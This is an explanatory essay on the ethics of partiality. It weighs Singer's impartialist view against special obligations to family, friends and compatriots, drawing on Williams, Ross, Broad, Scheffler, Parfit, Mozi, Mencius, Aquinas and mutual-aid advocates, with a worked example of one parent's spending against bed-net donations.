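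Favouring one's own race fails. Singer argues that it contributed to the worst crimes of the twentieth century without doing any good that could make up for them, and that societies can suppress it, as the desegregation of the American South shows. He also points out a gap in a similar list by the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who held that people inherit obligations from their family, city, tribe and nation. MacIntyre doesn't mention race. Singer suspects that he couldn't include it without admitting that we need to examine inherited obligations critically, from a standpoint outside them. (Singer also applies the test to fellow citizens, whose claims raise further questions about what states are for.)

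### One parent's budget

If a tie passes the test, Singer allows as much partiality as the goods of the relationship need, "but no more". Parents must give their children the necessities of life and their more important wants, and make them feel loved and protected, but they don't have to satisfy every desire. He thinks children in rich countries should grow up knowing that other people need help much more than they do. Couples and friends who share a concern for strangers also need less special treatment from each other.

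Suppose Maya spends $28,500 a year on her daughter. The table compares each item of that spending with the number of children's lives the same money would save through bed nets, at $5,500 per life.

| What Maya buys | Cost per year | Lives the money would save | Does the relationship need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food, clothes, health care and a share of the rent | $16,000 | 2.9 | Yes |
| Music lessons | $1,500 | 0.3 | Perhaps |
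| Private school | $11,000 | 2 | Usually not |

Seven years of private school cost as much as saving 14 children. If the free local school is decent, Maya's daughter would be just as loved and safe there, and Singer's limit rules out the fees. If other pupils bully her and no other free school has a place, the fees may buy the protection that a parent has to provide. The music lessons cost about as much as saving one child every four years. They are within the limit if music is one of her more important wants, but a parent who is paying for the lessons is badly placed to judge that.

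The money Maya spends on food and rent would save more lives if donated than the money she spends on school fees. If she had to justify each purchase separately, she could not justify feeding her daughter, because even if neglect were as bad for the girl as dying, donating the money would save nearly three other children. The impartial defence has to apply to parental care as a whole. Children need to know that their parents will feed them, and they couldn't rely on parents who reconsidered the matter at every meal. Singer can still assess the school fees separately, because parents can be reliably devoted without paying for a private school.

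But Singer doesn't think that justifying a practice justifies every act within it. When his mother developed dementia, he paid for her care at home, and critics accused him of violating his own standard. Hare suggested that the money was well spent, because Singer knew his mother and could see that she was getting excellent care. Singer replies that this may be right, but that if the money could clearly have done more good elsewhere, he was wrong to spend it on her. He says the same of any money he spends on himself or his family that would do more good as a donation. By that standard, much of what Maya buys for her daughter is wrong, although Singer would still want parents to be the kind of people who buy it.

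### One thought too many

Bernard Williams, an English philosopher and critic of utilitarianism, thought this approach misunderstood love. In "Persons, Character and Morality" he discusses a man who can save only one of two people in equal danger, one of whom is his wife. Nearly everyone agrees that he may save her. Some philosophers want to justify this with a general principle, such as that it is permissible to save one's wife in such situations. Williams replied that a man who needs the principle has "one thought too many". His wife might have hoped that his full reason would be that she was his wife.

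*The Alienation Objection*, an article on a website about utilitarianism, gives a similar example, adapted from the philosopher Michael Stocker. You visit a friend in hospital. When he thanks you for your concern, you explain that you calculated you could do more good there than at the soup kitchen, which already had enough staff.

Williams also argued that deep attachments to other people will sometimes conflict with impartial morality, because someone who loves his wife doesn't first check whether he has permission to save her. Without such attachments, he thought, a person would have too little in his life to give him a reason to go on living, and so would have no reason to care about morality either. He concluded that nobody can have a life worth living and also give impartial morality supreme importance.

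Singer agrees that the husband shouldn't be thinking about principles while his wife drowns. On the two-level view, such thoughts belong to times of reflection. But he says that philosophers who share Williams's view have "one thought too few". If we never reflected on our feelings, we couldn't tell which to encourage and which to resist, and a white Southerner who felt loyal to other whites would have no reason to doubt that loyalty.

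Singer's reply answers the complaint about what the husband was thinking during the rescue, but Williams was also asking for his full reason. If his wife asks him years later why he saved her, the complete answer on the two-level view still ends with the good that results when husbands are devoted to their wives. Railton's Juan shows that a loving man can give that answer without hurting anyone, but it is less clear that the answer gives the right reason.

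The example of racism also doesn't show that the extra thought has to be an impartial calculation. We can examine an attachment by asking whether it rests on false beliefs, whether it leads us to wrong other people, or whether the relationship is worth having. A critic can reject racial loyalty on those grounds and still hold that a wife's claim on her husband needs no justification from the general good. So although Singer is right that feelings need examining, Williams may be right that the examination can stop short of an impartial justification.

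### If the facts were different

A duty justified by its results can disappear if the results change. Suppose a drug let parents care equally about all children without becoming depressed or distant, or paid staff became better than parents at raising children. On the two-level view, parents might then have no reason to favour their own children.

Chappell and Meissner consider this possibility in *The Special Obligations Objection*. They accept that pure impartiality would be better in some imaginable situations, but they deny that it would be better in real life, even for people who could manage it. Adults' need for close relationships is only one reason for partiality. Young children also need particular people to be devoted to them, and everyone has reason to want the next generation to grow up emotionally healthy.

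They borrow an idea from the political philosopher Robert Goodin, who treats special obligations as general duties that society has divided up. Everyone has a reason to want every child cared for, and children are better cared for when each has particular adults in charge. Godwin had made nearly the same point in *Of Justice*, though he told readers to admit it "with great caution". On this view, when nobody is looking after an orphan or a refugee child, the division of duties has failed and the rest of us must take responsibility.

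Small children are unlikely to stop needing devoted adults, so the duty is fairly secure in practice. But it still seems to be the wrong kind of duty. If Maya learned that her daughter would do equally well with a family down the road, she wouldn't conclude that the girl had become someone else's responsibility. The test for racial loyalty raises a similar difficulty, because favouring one's own race would have passed if it had turned out to be harmless and impossible to suppress. Most people think there would still be something wrong with it. Singer can answer that our reactions come from a world in which racism has done terrible harm, so they are a poor guide to a world in which it has done none.

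### For her own sake

Even if parental love always did the most good, Maya's daughter might feel that her mother should love her for herself and not for the benefits to the world. *The Alienation Objection* answers this with an idea from Chappell's own work. Utilitarians often talk about promoting "overall wellbeing", which he thinks matters only because each person matters. On this view, wanting the greatest total is just wanting good things for each person. So Maya's reason for comforting her daughter is that it will help her daughter, and she doesn't need to think of the girl as a means to a larger total.

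This removes the coldness from the soup-kitchen speech, because the friend in hospital is himself the reason for the visit. The people queuing at the soup kitchen are reasons too, and may be stronger ones. The article adds that if we care more about people we know than about strangers, the mistake may be that we care too little about strangers. We pay close attention to the people around us, so we probably appreciate their value more accurately than that of people we ignore.

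Chappell's answer explains how Maya can care about her daughter for the girl's own sake. But it gives her just as much reason to act for any other child's sake, and it gives no special weight to the fact that this child is hers. The wife in Williams's example presumably hoped to matter more to her husband than the other person in danger did.

A commenter in the online discussion *Impartial ethics and personal decisions* argues that if we should favour family because family relationships are so valuable, we should also be willing to sacrifice a good relationship with a brother to save two equally good ones between poor children in Africa. A two-level theorist can reply that people willing to make such trades couldn't have good relationships with their brothers in the first place, which is a reason not to be that sort of person. But if the chance came anyway, it would still be impartially better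 to save the other two relationships.

### One child against five

The conflict is clearest when a parent can save either her own child or five others. Chappell and Meissner say that the right choice is to save the five, each of whom matters as much as her own child, but that the right attitude is to love her child so strongly that she will probably save her child instead. Parfit called such an act *blameless wrongdoing*, a wrong act that comes from motives it is good to have. Railton's sophisticated consequentialist also accepts that good dispositions can lead to wrong acts. He might train himself to react immediately in emergencies because hesitating is usually worse. If his quick reaction did harm, he would still consider it a mistake.

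Godwin's second thought about the fire, that saving the five would mean breaking a valuable habit, probably doesn't fully justify the parent. One exception in a lifetime would probably do little damage to the general practice of parental love, and four extra lives are a great deal to set against that damage. Most people think the parent did nothing wrong, not merely that she is blameless, and many would think worse of a mother who let her daughter die to save the larger number.

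Chappell and Meissner doubt that we should trust this reaction. Evolution would have made parents feel this way whether or not the feeling was justified, and people have been equally sure of preferences for their own race or religion. They also argue that the alternatives are worse. A parent who would always save her own child would let a billion other children die. Most defenders of partiality say that at some number she must save the others, but they then have to explain why that number is, say, 1,000 rather than 900 or 1,100. A utilitarian who values partiality only for its usefulness can draw the line wherever it does the most good.

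The arbitrariness of any exact cutoff is less of a problem than it seems. No exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest, yet some men are clearly bald and others clearly aren't. Similarly, a mother may clearly be allowed to save her daughter rather than two strangers, and clearly not be allowed to save her rather than a billion, with a wide range of uncertain cases in between. Counting all lives equally avoids this uncertainty, but it requires her to let her daughter die to save two strangers, the conclusion that led people to look for another view.

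Their other argument uses Parfit's example, the *Parent's Dilemma*. Suppose Maya teaches maths and her neighbour teaches French. Maya's daughter is struggling with French and the neighbour's son with maths. Each parent has one free hour and must decide how to use it without knowing what the other will do. A child gains 1 from an hour with their own parent and 3 from an hour with the other parent. Whatever the neighbour does, Maya's daughter gains more if Maya teaches her, and the same is true of the neighbour and his son. But if both parents put their own children first, each child gains 1 instead of the 3 they would have gained if the parents had taught each other's children.

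Parfit thought that a moral theory should at least not defeat its own aims when everyone follows it successfully. He suggested that partial parents could revise their view and cooperate in cases where it would otherwise defeat its aims, whenever they expect enough others to do so. Chappell and Meissner think this revision looks ad hoc if partiality is fundamental to ethics. But Maya can see its appeal without an impartial theory. If she loves her daughter and can trust her neighbour, she has a good reason to teach the boy maths, because her daughter will then learn French.

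## Special obligations that do not rest on impartial benefit

On the two-level view, Maya owes her daughter special care because the world goes better when parents give it. Many philosophers think that being the girl's mother is reason enough. They accept that parental devotion usually does good, but they think Maya would still owe her daughter special care even if the world were slightly better off without it.

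### Broad and Ross

The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad named this outlook in 1942 in *Certain Features in Moore's Ethical Doctrines*. He contrasts it with *ethical neutralism*, the view that each person's one basic duty is to produce the greatest balance of good experiences over bad, no matter who has them. He considers neutralism equivalent to Sidgwick's axiom that a rational being ought to aim at good in general. Broad thinks neutralism conflicts with common sense because it is too selfish in some cases and too universal in others. For example, it implies that a mother should eat the last peach herself if she would enjoy it slightly more than her daughter would, and should give it to a stranger who would enjoy it more than either of them.

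Most people instead accept what Broad calls *self-referential altruism*. It is altruism because they think people should sometimes give up a good deal of their own happiness for others. It is self-referential because who has the strongest claims depends on who is giving. Broad pictures each person at the centre of a set of circles. The innermost circle contains parents, children, loved ones and people who have made sacrifices for that person. The outermost contains people and animals to whom the person owes only common humanity. The closer relationships are the "ultimate and sufficient ground" of the stronger duties.

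This outlook doesn't contradict itself. G. E. Moore, another Cambridge philosopher, had argued that egoism is self-contradictory because each man's good can't be the only good. Broad replied that an egoist need not claim that his own good is the only good, and can say instead that each person ought to aim at something different. In the same way, the view that each parent ought to put their own children first gives parents different aims without contradicting itself.

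Broad (1971) did not think that common sense settles the question. *Self and others* suggests how a neutralist could explain away the common belief in special obligations. Societies whose members made sacrifices for the group would tend to defeat both societies whose members made none and societies whose members sacrificed themselves just as readily for outsiders. After centuries of conflict, most surviving societies would approve of sacrifice for their own side and disapprove of extending it further, even if neutralism were true. This explains loyalty to a group better than a mother's devotion to her child, and it doesn't show that either is mistaken. But it weakens any argument for special obligations that relies only on how many people believe in them.

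In *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, the Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross (1930) objects that utilitarians treat other people only as possible beneficiaries of our actions. Other people can also be our creditors, spouses, children, friends or fellow countrymen, and he thinks each of these relationships creates a *prima facie duty*, which we ought to fulfil unless a weightier duty conflicts with it. In his view, we should break a promise to meet a friend for some trivial purpose if we need to help the victims of an accident. But if keeping the promise and helping someone else would do equal good, we should keep it.

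Ross lists duties to keep promises, make up for wrongs, return services, prevent people from being happier or less happy than they deserve, benefit others, improve oneself and avoid injuring anyone. He does not list family duties separately. A grown son's duty to his parents might come under returning services, and a mother's duty to her baby might rest on a promise implied in having a child. Lange (2022) therefore suggests in *The ethics of partiality* that Ross could count as a *reductionist*, someone who explains family duties in terms of more general ones, such as keeping promises or protecting people whom our actions have made vulnerable. *Non-reductionists* think that at least some duties come from the relationship itself.

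Brothers are a difficult case for reductionists. They didn't choose each other, and one may need help before he has ever done the other a favour. *Families, Nations, and Strangers* (Scheffler, 1995) discusses the voluntarist objection, that people can acquire special duties only by doing something to take them on. Anyone who accepts it must say that the brothers owe each other nothing special until they have made some commitment or accepted some benefit. Scheffler also points out that people don't usually think parents' special duties depend on having committed themselves to putting their children first.

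Ross thought his general principles were as self-evident as the axioms of arithmetic, and admitted that he could only ask doubters to reflect again. But Sidgwick had claimed the same status for his axiom of benevolence, which implies that special duties must be justified by impartial benefit. A defender of special duties therefore needs to explain why a relationship should matter. Philosophers have looked for the explanation in a person's own projects, in the relationship or in the other person.

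### Projects

Bernard Williams thought that some of our commitments, which he called ground projects, make us who we are. *Permissible Partiality, Projects, and Plural Agency* (Stroud, 2010) uses a similar idea to explain why morality permits us to favour particular people. Stroud first considers a permission to give extra weight to our own interests, as in Scheffler's original prerogative, but this doesn't cover our friends. If the permission also covered people related to us in certain fixed ways, it would let a woman favour a sister she doesn't care about over people in greater need, which seems pointless. If it covered everything we care about, a devoted Red Sox fan could put the baseball team's interests ahead of those of people in urgent need.

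Stroud concludes that the permission should protect our projects, the things we devote time and energy to. Moral demands apply only to beings who can act, and all such beings have projects. She argues that a morality that gave our projects no special weight would in effect require us to stop being agents. We share many of our projects with other people. Stroud practises the piano with her daughter every evening and works with her students on their philosophy, and she thinks doing these things together matters more to the relationship than any benefit she provides.

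Her own teaching fits this account well. She spends hours on her students' essays although other people's students may need the help more, but if she were giving money away, she would be no more likely to give it to her students than to anyone else. Her partiality is limited to the work they do together.

The same limit affects other relationships. If the cellist in Stroud's quintet can't afford a new bow, Stroud may be permitted to buy her one with money that could have gone to famine relief, because the quintet needs it. Stroud has no such permission if the cellist needs money for something else. The account also doesn't easily cover a newborn baby, who can't share a project with anyone, or an old friend who has lived thousands of miles away for years.

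Stroud explains only why we *may* favour people. Lange describes a more general problem with basing duties on projects. Someone whose project is playing the drums can give it up without doing anything wrong, but a father can't do the same with his daughter. One possible reply is that joint projects create duties to the other people in them, but this doesn't explain our duties to a newborn.

### Relationships

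The philosophers Samuel Scheffler, Niko Kolodny and Joseph Raz base special duties on the relationship itself. They think we should value a friendship or family tie for its own sake and not only for its benefits. Someone who values a friendship this way will see a friend's trouble as a reason to act. After his 1994 lecture, Scheffler argued that we have special responsibilities in relationships we have good reason to value, whether or not we actually value them. On this view, a father who has lost interest in his daughter still has responsibilities to her, and a daughter whose father abused her may owe him nothing.

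This account works well for the newborn and the distant friend. It also explains why a man may give up tennis because it bores him but may not stop helping his elderly parents for that reason.

In *Solving the Puzzle of Partiality*, Sungwoo Um doubts that relationships have value of their own. He thinks it absurd to say that the bond between a parent and child is valuable apart from how it makes their lives better. The philosopher Simon Keller objects that when we help a friend, we are thinking about the friend, not the friendship. Most patients would rather hear a visitor say "I came to see you" than "I came for the sake of our relationship". Lange reports Kolodny's reply that someone can value a relationship and still focus their concern on the other person.

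Um argues instead that the value lies in what people do together. Suppose Jayden's father thinks hard about what his son would like, saves up and gives him a toy gorilla for Christmas, while Alice gets the same toy from an anonymous donor. Only Jayden receives it as an expression of his father's love. Pleasing Jayden also makes his father happier, and Jayden wants his father to be happy. Um thinks such exchanges are part of living well. His account gives Maya a reason to choose a present for her daughter herself, but it less clearly gives her a reason to pay for expensive things that would be just as good coming from anyone. He also limits the account to close relationships and leaves open whether anything similar holds between fellow citizens.

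### The particular person

Keller thinks our reason for helping a friend is simply the friend. In his main example, as Um explains it, you are on the lower level of a pier, holding a life preserver, and someone on the upper level tells you what he can see. He shouts first that there is someone in the water, then that it is a good friend of yours, and finally that it is Donald. Keller thinks your motive is complete only when you know it is Donald, and that learning he is inhaling water through his nose and not his mouth would add nothing to it.

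Keller still has to explain why Donald's good gives you a reason that it doesn't give everyone. He uses the philosopher Jonathan Dancy's distinction between a reason and an *enabler*, a background condition without which the reason wouldn't count. If you promised to drive someone to the airport, your promise is the reason to do it. The fact that nobody forced you to promise is an enabler, not a further reason. In Keller's view, your friendship is an enabler, and Donald's good is the reason.

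Um objects that the example has only one person in the water, so the fact that somebody is drowning is reason enough to throw the life preserver. If Donald and a stranger are both drowning, they are equally valuable, and your reason to choose Donald is that he is your friend. If you fix a friend's car and someone asks why you chose hers, "because it will be good for her" doesn't answer the question, since it would be good for any stranded driver. Keller describes well what a loving person thinks about, but when we have to choose between people, friendship must be a larger part of our reason than he allows.

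### Which relationships count

In *(Im)partiality*, Gronholz sets out the charge that favouring a friend is arbitrary in the same way as racism. If his friend Chelsea is no more valuable than a stranger, why treat her better? A defender of special duties can answer that favouring Chelsea doesn't require thinking she is more valuable, whereas racists usually believe, wrongly, that their own race is worth more. But a racist could give up that belief and say only that white people are *his* people, just as Maya's daughter is *her* child.

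Scheffler's list of groups that people have thought create special duties includes families, neighbours, unions, classmates, gangs and races. He explains that almost any group that matters to its members can seem to them to create duties, while outsiders who disapprove of the group see none. A strong feeling of loyalty is therefore poor evidence of a duty.

Singer rejects racial loyalty because of its effects on everyone. Stroud can reject it without counting those effects, because a man who wants to favour his ethnic group has no joint project with its millions of members. On the relationship account, partiality between two white strangers would need something between them to value. Kolodny looks at the encounters that make up a relationship. When one person helps another, the second has reason to be grateful, and a long history of mutual care can matter in a similar way. Strangers of the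 same colour have no such history. Keller can point out that the racist on the pier chooses before he knows who is in the water, so he is responding to a type and not to a person. But Keller has no obvious way of explaining, from the value of individuals alone, why friendship is an enabler and skin colour isn't.

A white-supremacist club is harder to exclude, because its members have worked together for years and may be loyal friends. All three accounts seem to need a further rule that a relationship gives no one a reason to wrong other people. This rule doesn't bring back the impartial test, because it doesn't depend on whether the club increases total wellbeing. It also allows members of a persecuted minority to feel special duties to one another if they have protected each other for generations.

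### Parfit's argument that common-sense morality defeats itself

Parfit's objection does not depend on any of these explanations. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) argues that if everyone succeeds in putting their own children first, those children can end up worse off. In the Parent's Dilemma, Maya and her neighbour must each choose whose child to teach. The dilemma remains even if an hour with a child's own parent is worth 2 instead of 1, as long as an hour with the other parent is still worth 3.

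| | Neighbour teaches his son | Neighbour teaches Maya's daughter |
|---|---|---|
| **Maya teaches her daughter** | Daughter 2, son 2 | Daughter 5, son 0 |
| **Maya teaches the neighbour's son** | Daughter 0, son 5 | Daughter 3, son 3 |

Whatever the neighbour does, Maya's daughter gets 2 more if Maya teaches her. The neighbour is in the same position with his son, so both put their own child first, and each child gets 2 when they could have had 3.

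Parfit calls a theory *directly collectively self-defeating* if everyone's following it successfully is certain to make each person achieve the aims it gives them less fully. Maya and her neighbour have both followed their principles correctly. Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal?*, notes that Parfit thinks self-interest, consequentialism and common-sense morality can each defeat themselves in some way, but that only common-sense morality thereby fails in its own terms.

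Parfit complains of a worse outcome, but he says this does not assume consequentialism, because the outcome is worse by each parent's own standard. Maya wants her daughter to do well, and her daughter gets 2 instead of 3. The problem remains even if what matters is that parents care for their children themselves. Suppose Maya and her neighbour work at the same hospital, and each can rearrange the rota to give either themselves one free evening with their own child or the other parent two with theirs. Whatever the other does, each gains an evening by taking the free evening for themselves, but if both do so, each gets one evening instead of two.

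Two parents who can't communicate will rarely face exactly these choices, but large groups often do. Parfit's example is a village of poor fishermen whose catches are shrinking because they overfish. Each can feed his children slightly better by catching as much as he can, whatever the others do, but if they all do this, all their children will go hungrier.

He also works out when a parent ought to cooperate even though some others won't. Suppose ten parents can each do something that makes their own child 2 worse off but gives 0.5 to every child in the group, including their own. A parent who contributes alone leaves their child 1.5 worse off. If five contribute, each contributor's child gains 2.5 and loses 2, ending up 0.5 better off than if nobody had contributed. Parfit therefore thinks five is a natural threshold, and that each parent ought to contribute if they expect at least five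 contributors. Holding back would still leave a parent's own child 1.5 better off than contributing, but at the expense of the contributors' children.

### Replies to Parfit

If parents can talk to each other, common-sense morality already contains a solution. Maya can promise to teach the neighbour's son on condition that the neighbour teaches her daughter. Making that promise is the best thing she can do for her own child, and once they have both made it, each has a duty to keep it. Parfit accepts this, and argues that parents who can't communicate should do what they would have promised to do, at least when they expect enough others to do the same. This answers much of the charge that his revision of common-sense morality is ad hoc, because partial parents would have chosen it themselves.

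Parents' love for their children limits how far this revision can go. Parfit imagines two strangers who each have four children in mortal danger. Each can save either one of their own children or three of the other's, and they can't communicate. If both save their own, two children live, and if both save the other's, six do. Parfit thinks that people who love their children may find it impossible to save the other person's children instead, and that it is better on the whole for them to keep loving their own. But parents who love their children can still limit their catch of fish to prevent overfishing.

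Someone could also deny that a morality has to work when a whole group follows it. An egoist can say that his theory is about what is rational for each person and was never meant as a rule for society. Parfit thinks this defence is much less plausible for a moral theory, since on most accounts morality is about how we should all act.

Parfit's argument does not undermine special duties in a large class of cases. In all his examples, each parent's own child gains if all the parents cooperate. But if Maya gives up her daughter's school fees to pay for bed nets, other children gain and her daughter loses, and the mother overseas can do nothing for Maya's daughter in return. Parfit considers extending his argument to a theory on which everyone tries to achieve everyone's aims, but sees that it doesn't apply there, because most people's aims would be better achieved but not everyone's. So his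 argument gives rich parents good reason to cooperate over the schools, fisheries and climate that their own children depend on, but no reason to treat strangers' children as they treat their own.

### How many strangers outweigh a child?

Hardly anyone thinks special duties always come first. Parfit says that he ought not to save his child from a cut or bruise when he could save a stranger's life instead, but that he ought to save his child from some harm even if a stranger would suffer a somewhat greater one. It is hard to settle how much greater the stranger's harm must be before it takes priority. Ross thought there was no rule for weighing duties, and compared weighing them to judging how beautiful a poem is on the whole.

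We can describe Maya's partiality more exactly by multiplying the good she does for her daughter by some number, W. If W is 10, she should save her daughter rather than nine strangers, but not rather than eleven. Her daughter's private school costs $11,000 a year, enough to save two children's lives with bed nets. If a year at the school does the girl a fiftieth as much good as saving her life would, W has to be more than 100 for the fees to outweigh the nets. But with a W that high, Maya would also let 100 strangers die to save her daughter. Many people who approve of paying the fees would hesitate to accept that.

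Broad measures the strength of a duty differently. He says that our duty to one person is more urgent than our duty to another if we should secure a certain minimum for the first before we begin to consider the second, and that the higher the minimum, the more urgent the duty. On this view, the girl's food, rent and health care come first, and once they are secure, strangers' needs can count against her school fees. Read strictly, though, it would also put her life ahead of a billion others. A more plausible view combines the two approaches, giving a high but finite weight to what a child needs and a much lower one to extras.

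Most people think these duties give us little freedom to harm strangers. Ross thought the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to help them, so we should not usually kill one person to keep another alive, or steal from one to give to another. If Maya's daughter and a stranger's child both need medicine, and the last dose belongs to the other child, Maya may not take it. But Scheffler points out that some people think a special duty can justify a smaller wrong. If Maya's daughter breaks her wrist, Maya might be allowed to borrow a neighbour's car without asking and drive her to hospital, though she shouldn't do this for a stranger.

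Special duties may also make it worse to harm someone close to us than a stranger. Suppose someone is driving a runaway trolley towards a fork, with his brother trapped on one track and a stranger on the other. Scheffler reports the view that he ought to steer towards the stranger. Most people would probably agree, but the driver has to hit one of them, so the case doesn't show that it would be permissible for him to push a stranger in front of the trolley to save his brother.

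### What special duties leave for strangers

Scheffler also describes an objection on behalf of those left out. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carl owe each other only what everyone owes everyone. Then Ann and Ben join a rewarding group, and each must now put the other's interests ahead of Carl's. Besides the pleasures of membership, which Carl lacks, they now have stronger claims to each other's help. If they are richer than he is, the new duties widen the gap. Scheffler notes that many people find this *distributive objection* strongest against duties between fellow citizens, but that it is equally relevant to wealthy families.

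Lange mentions the reply that Ann and Ben owe Carl no less than before, but owe each other more. This is a good answer if they can help both Carl and each other. If they can't, Carl loses help he would otherwise have had. The objection is a reason to limit Ann and Ben's duties to each other to what the relationship requires, especially when Carl is much poorer, but it doesn't show that they have no such duties.

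A limited duty to a child leaves a good deal of a parent's money free for other uses. Maya spends $17,500 of her $70,000 a year on her daughter's necessities and music lessons. She also has her own living costs and may owe something to ageing parents or a friend in trouble, but her duty to her daughter gives her no reason to spend what remains on a holiday instead of bed nets.

Ross's list of duties would make this remainder hard to keep. He recognized a duty to improve one's own mind and character, so Maya might justify learning the oboe. But he listed no duty to give oneself a good time, and he thought people must do as much good as they can when no other duty conflicts. Broad thought common-sense morality was less demanding. Under it, everyone must make some sacrifice for strangers, and the few who give up much more are admired, but others aren't expected to do the same. To defend the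 holiday, Maya needs to appeal to her duties to her family and also to something like this limit or Scheffler's prerogative to favour herself.

These duties also affect which gifts count as charity. If friendship creates a duty, the woman who wants to give £1,000 to her father's hospice may have to pay her friend's rent first, though a very large benefit to strangers could outweigh the friend's claim. Ross also lists gratitude as a duty, so she may owe part of her gift to the hospice as thanks to the nurses. A warm letter and £200 might be enough, and she could then spend the other £800 wherever it would help strangers most.

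## Duties to community and country

Maya has met few of the people in her town and almost none of her compatriots. If she owes them more than she owes people abroad, the reason can't be love or shared projects. Yet many people place all these duties on a single scale, strongest towards family, weaker towards neighbours, weaker still towards compatriots, and weakest towards foreigners.

### Inclusive care and graded love

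People have argued about that scale for at least 2,400 years. The Chinese thinker Mozi lived in the fifth century BCE, when rival states were often at war. He blamed wars, feuds and robbery on people's habit of caring only for their own side. His remedy was *jian ai*, usually translated as "inclusive care" or "impartial care". He thought that rulers who regarded other states as they regard their own would have no reason to attack them, and that the same would hold between families.

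The *Mozi*, the book named after the philosopher Mozi, answers the complaint that inclusive care would make people bad sons. Suppose a man is leaving for war and must entrust his parents, wife and children to a friend. One friend looks after other people's families as he does his own. The other thinks this absurd and lets his friends go hungry. Mozi says anyone would choose the first, even someone who calls inclusive care foolish. The argument leaves out a third kind of friend, who neglects strangers but would do anything for his friends' families, and many people would choose him.

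Mozi's second argument is stronger. A son who wants others to treat his parents well should start by helping theirs, because people tend to repay kindness. Like Parfit's Parent's Dilemma, this suggests that people who look after only their own families can leave every family worse off.

Mencius, a Confucian philosopher of the fourth century BCE, replied that inclusive care amounts to having no father. In the book of his teachings, a follower of Mozi called Yi Zhi says that love has no degrees but that we should start practising it with our parents. Mencius asks whether Yi Zhi really believes that a man feels the same affection for his neighbour's baby as for his brother's. Confucians thought that love for family comes first and that concern for others grows out of it, so a good person respects the elders in his own family and then extends that respect to elders in other families.

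Mencius thought strangers' lives mattered. In his best-known example, he says that anyone who saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm and pity, without any thought of winning praise or the parents' favour. He and Singer could have agreed about the child in the pond. But Mencius took this reaction as the beginning of compassion, which people must cultivate at home before they can extend it to others, while Singer takes it as evidence of a duty we already have to people anywhere in the world.

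### The Christian order of love

About seven centuries after Mencius, Augustine's *On Christian Doctrine* took a position much like Yi Zhi's. Augustine writes that "all men are to be loved equally", but that since nobody can do good to everyone, we should give special regard to the people whom accidents of time, place or circumstance bring close to us. If someone could give a thing to only one of two people, and neither had a greater claim through need or relationship, he thinks the fairest course would be to draw lots. He regards the chance that connects us more closely with some people than with others as a similar kind of lot.

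On this reasoning, a neighbour's good isn't worth more than a foreigner's, and closeness only settles whom to help when their claims are otherwise equal. But the claims are often unequal, and a donor today can reach people whom a fourth-century farmer could not. If a child abroad will die without help and a neighbour wants a new fence, Augustine's example gives Maya no reason to favour the neighbour for being closer.

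The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas gave closeness a larger role, though he thought that who comes first depends on the matter. Kin come first in some matters, fellow citizens in civic ones and fellow believers in spiritual ones. He made an exception for urgent need, holding that a person should sometimes help a stranger in extreme need before his own father, if his father's need is less urgent.

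The philosopher David Oderberg defends a modern version of this view in *The Order of Charity* (2021). He ranks spouse first, followed by children, parents, siblings, other relatives, friends, people in the same place, people in the same country and finally everyone else. The ranking is only a presumption, because what we owe someone also depends on the kind of good at stake and how badly they need it. Oderberg puts a person's moral development above health, and health above money. He also thinks special roles can change the order, so an employee should listen to her manager rather than her parents about how to do her job.

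Oderberg argues that charity should weaken as relationships become more remote, mainly because we have less control over the good of remote people. In his view, loving someone fully includes being ready to act for their good, and it is rational to be ready only to the extent that we can affect it. We have the most control over our own good, less over that of people close to us, and very little over that of remote strangers. He says this control depends mainly on emotional and psychological bonds rather than physical distance, which is why someone may leave money to a descendant who isn't born yet instead of to a stranger living nearby.

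The argument works well for a friend in a crisis, who may listen to Maya and to nobody else. It works much less well for compatriots. Maya has no closer bond with a stranger at the other end of her country than with one just across the border. Distance also does not always reduce her control when the help is money, since $5,500 spent on bed nets probably does more for someone's survival than anything she could buy for most people in her town.

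Oderberg's position leaves some room for giving abroad. He thinks an aid worker who goes to Borneo to treat people she has never met acts with charity, as long as she doesn't wrong her family by going. He also sees "nothing magical" about countries, and thinks they matter because they make it realistic for people to care for one another. But he rejects the ideal of a global citizen with no special ties to any place, and he gives no rule for weighing a compatriot's moderate need against a foreigner's desperate one.

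### Mutual aid

Many people who feel a duty to their community join groups that help directly. In a *mutual aid* network, people, usually from one area, offer, receive and exchange money, goods, services and care. In *Solidarity Over Charity*, Pearlman (2023) defends mutual aid as an alternative to effective altruism, drawing on her own local group. One member wrote that she had not had her hair done since her teenage daughter died of cancer, and several others offered to come to her house and do it.

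Pearlman argues against people, especially utilitarians, who think that everyone has a duty to do the most good possible. She accepts that someone can give a tenth of her income to highly effective charities and also take part in mutual aid. An earlier version of the argument, the APA Blog's *In Tension* (2022), includes the same concession. So she disputes the duty to do the most good as well as impartiality.

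Pearlman's central example is John, a homeless man wrapped in a thin blanket at 10 degrees Fahrenheit (−12°C). The local shelter is closed during the day. A passer-by can spend $8 on a hot drink and a sandwich for him, or send the money abroad to treat about nine children for parasitic worms. Pearlman thinks that buying John the meal is morally good, even though a utilitarian who believes in a duty to maximise would have to call it wrong. She argues that solidarity and care have value in themselves, and that effective altruists can value them only for their results. She adds that taking out a phone in front of John and donating the $8 to the children instead would insult him.

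She is surely right about the insult, but that explains how to treat John once the two have met and talked. It doesn't show that someone planning a year's giving should choose a local group over a charity abroad.

The gap between the two uses of $8 is also smaller than the number of children suggests, since most of the nine would never have become seriously ill. On GiveWell's figures, $8 spent on bed nets does about as much good as doubling a very poor person's consumption for ten weeks. Local help may sometimes do as much good. When police raids left people in Pearlman's town without heaters for their tents, her group raised money for new ones, which cost hundreds of dollars. A $300 heater would do as much good as $300 spent on nets if it had about one chance in eighteen of saving a life, not counting the comfort it gives. A man had frozen to death beside a park bench in the town, so those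 odds aren't absurd.

Readers of the 2022 version made two objections. The first is that effective altruists can support mutual aid whenever it does more good, and that when it does less, its special value can't excuse letting people die, just as the value of getting to know one's neighbours can't excuse leaving a drowning child to chat with one of them. Pearlman can answer that the example assumes the duty she denies, because she thinks we may fulfil a general duty to relieve suffering in several ways. The second objection is that mutual aid is unfair, because it favours people who are likeable and well connected, and who live among others with something to spare.

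Pearlman's account of its limits supports the second objection. Her group had to ration fuel cards and stop taking requests for rent because it couldn't meet the demand. Volunteers burn out, and interest rises in a crisis and falls afterwards, although some people, such as disabled people, need help all the time. A village where everyone lives on $700 a year may have just as much solidarity but far less to share.

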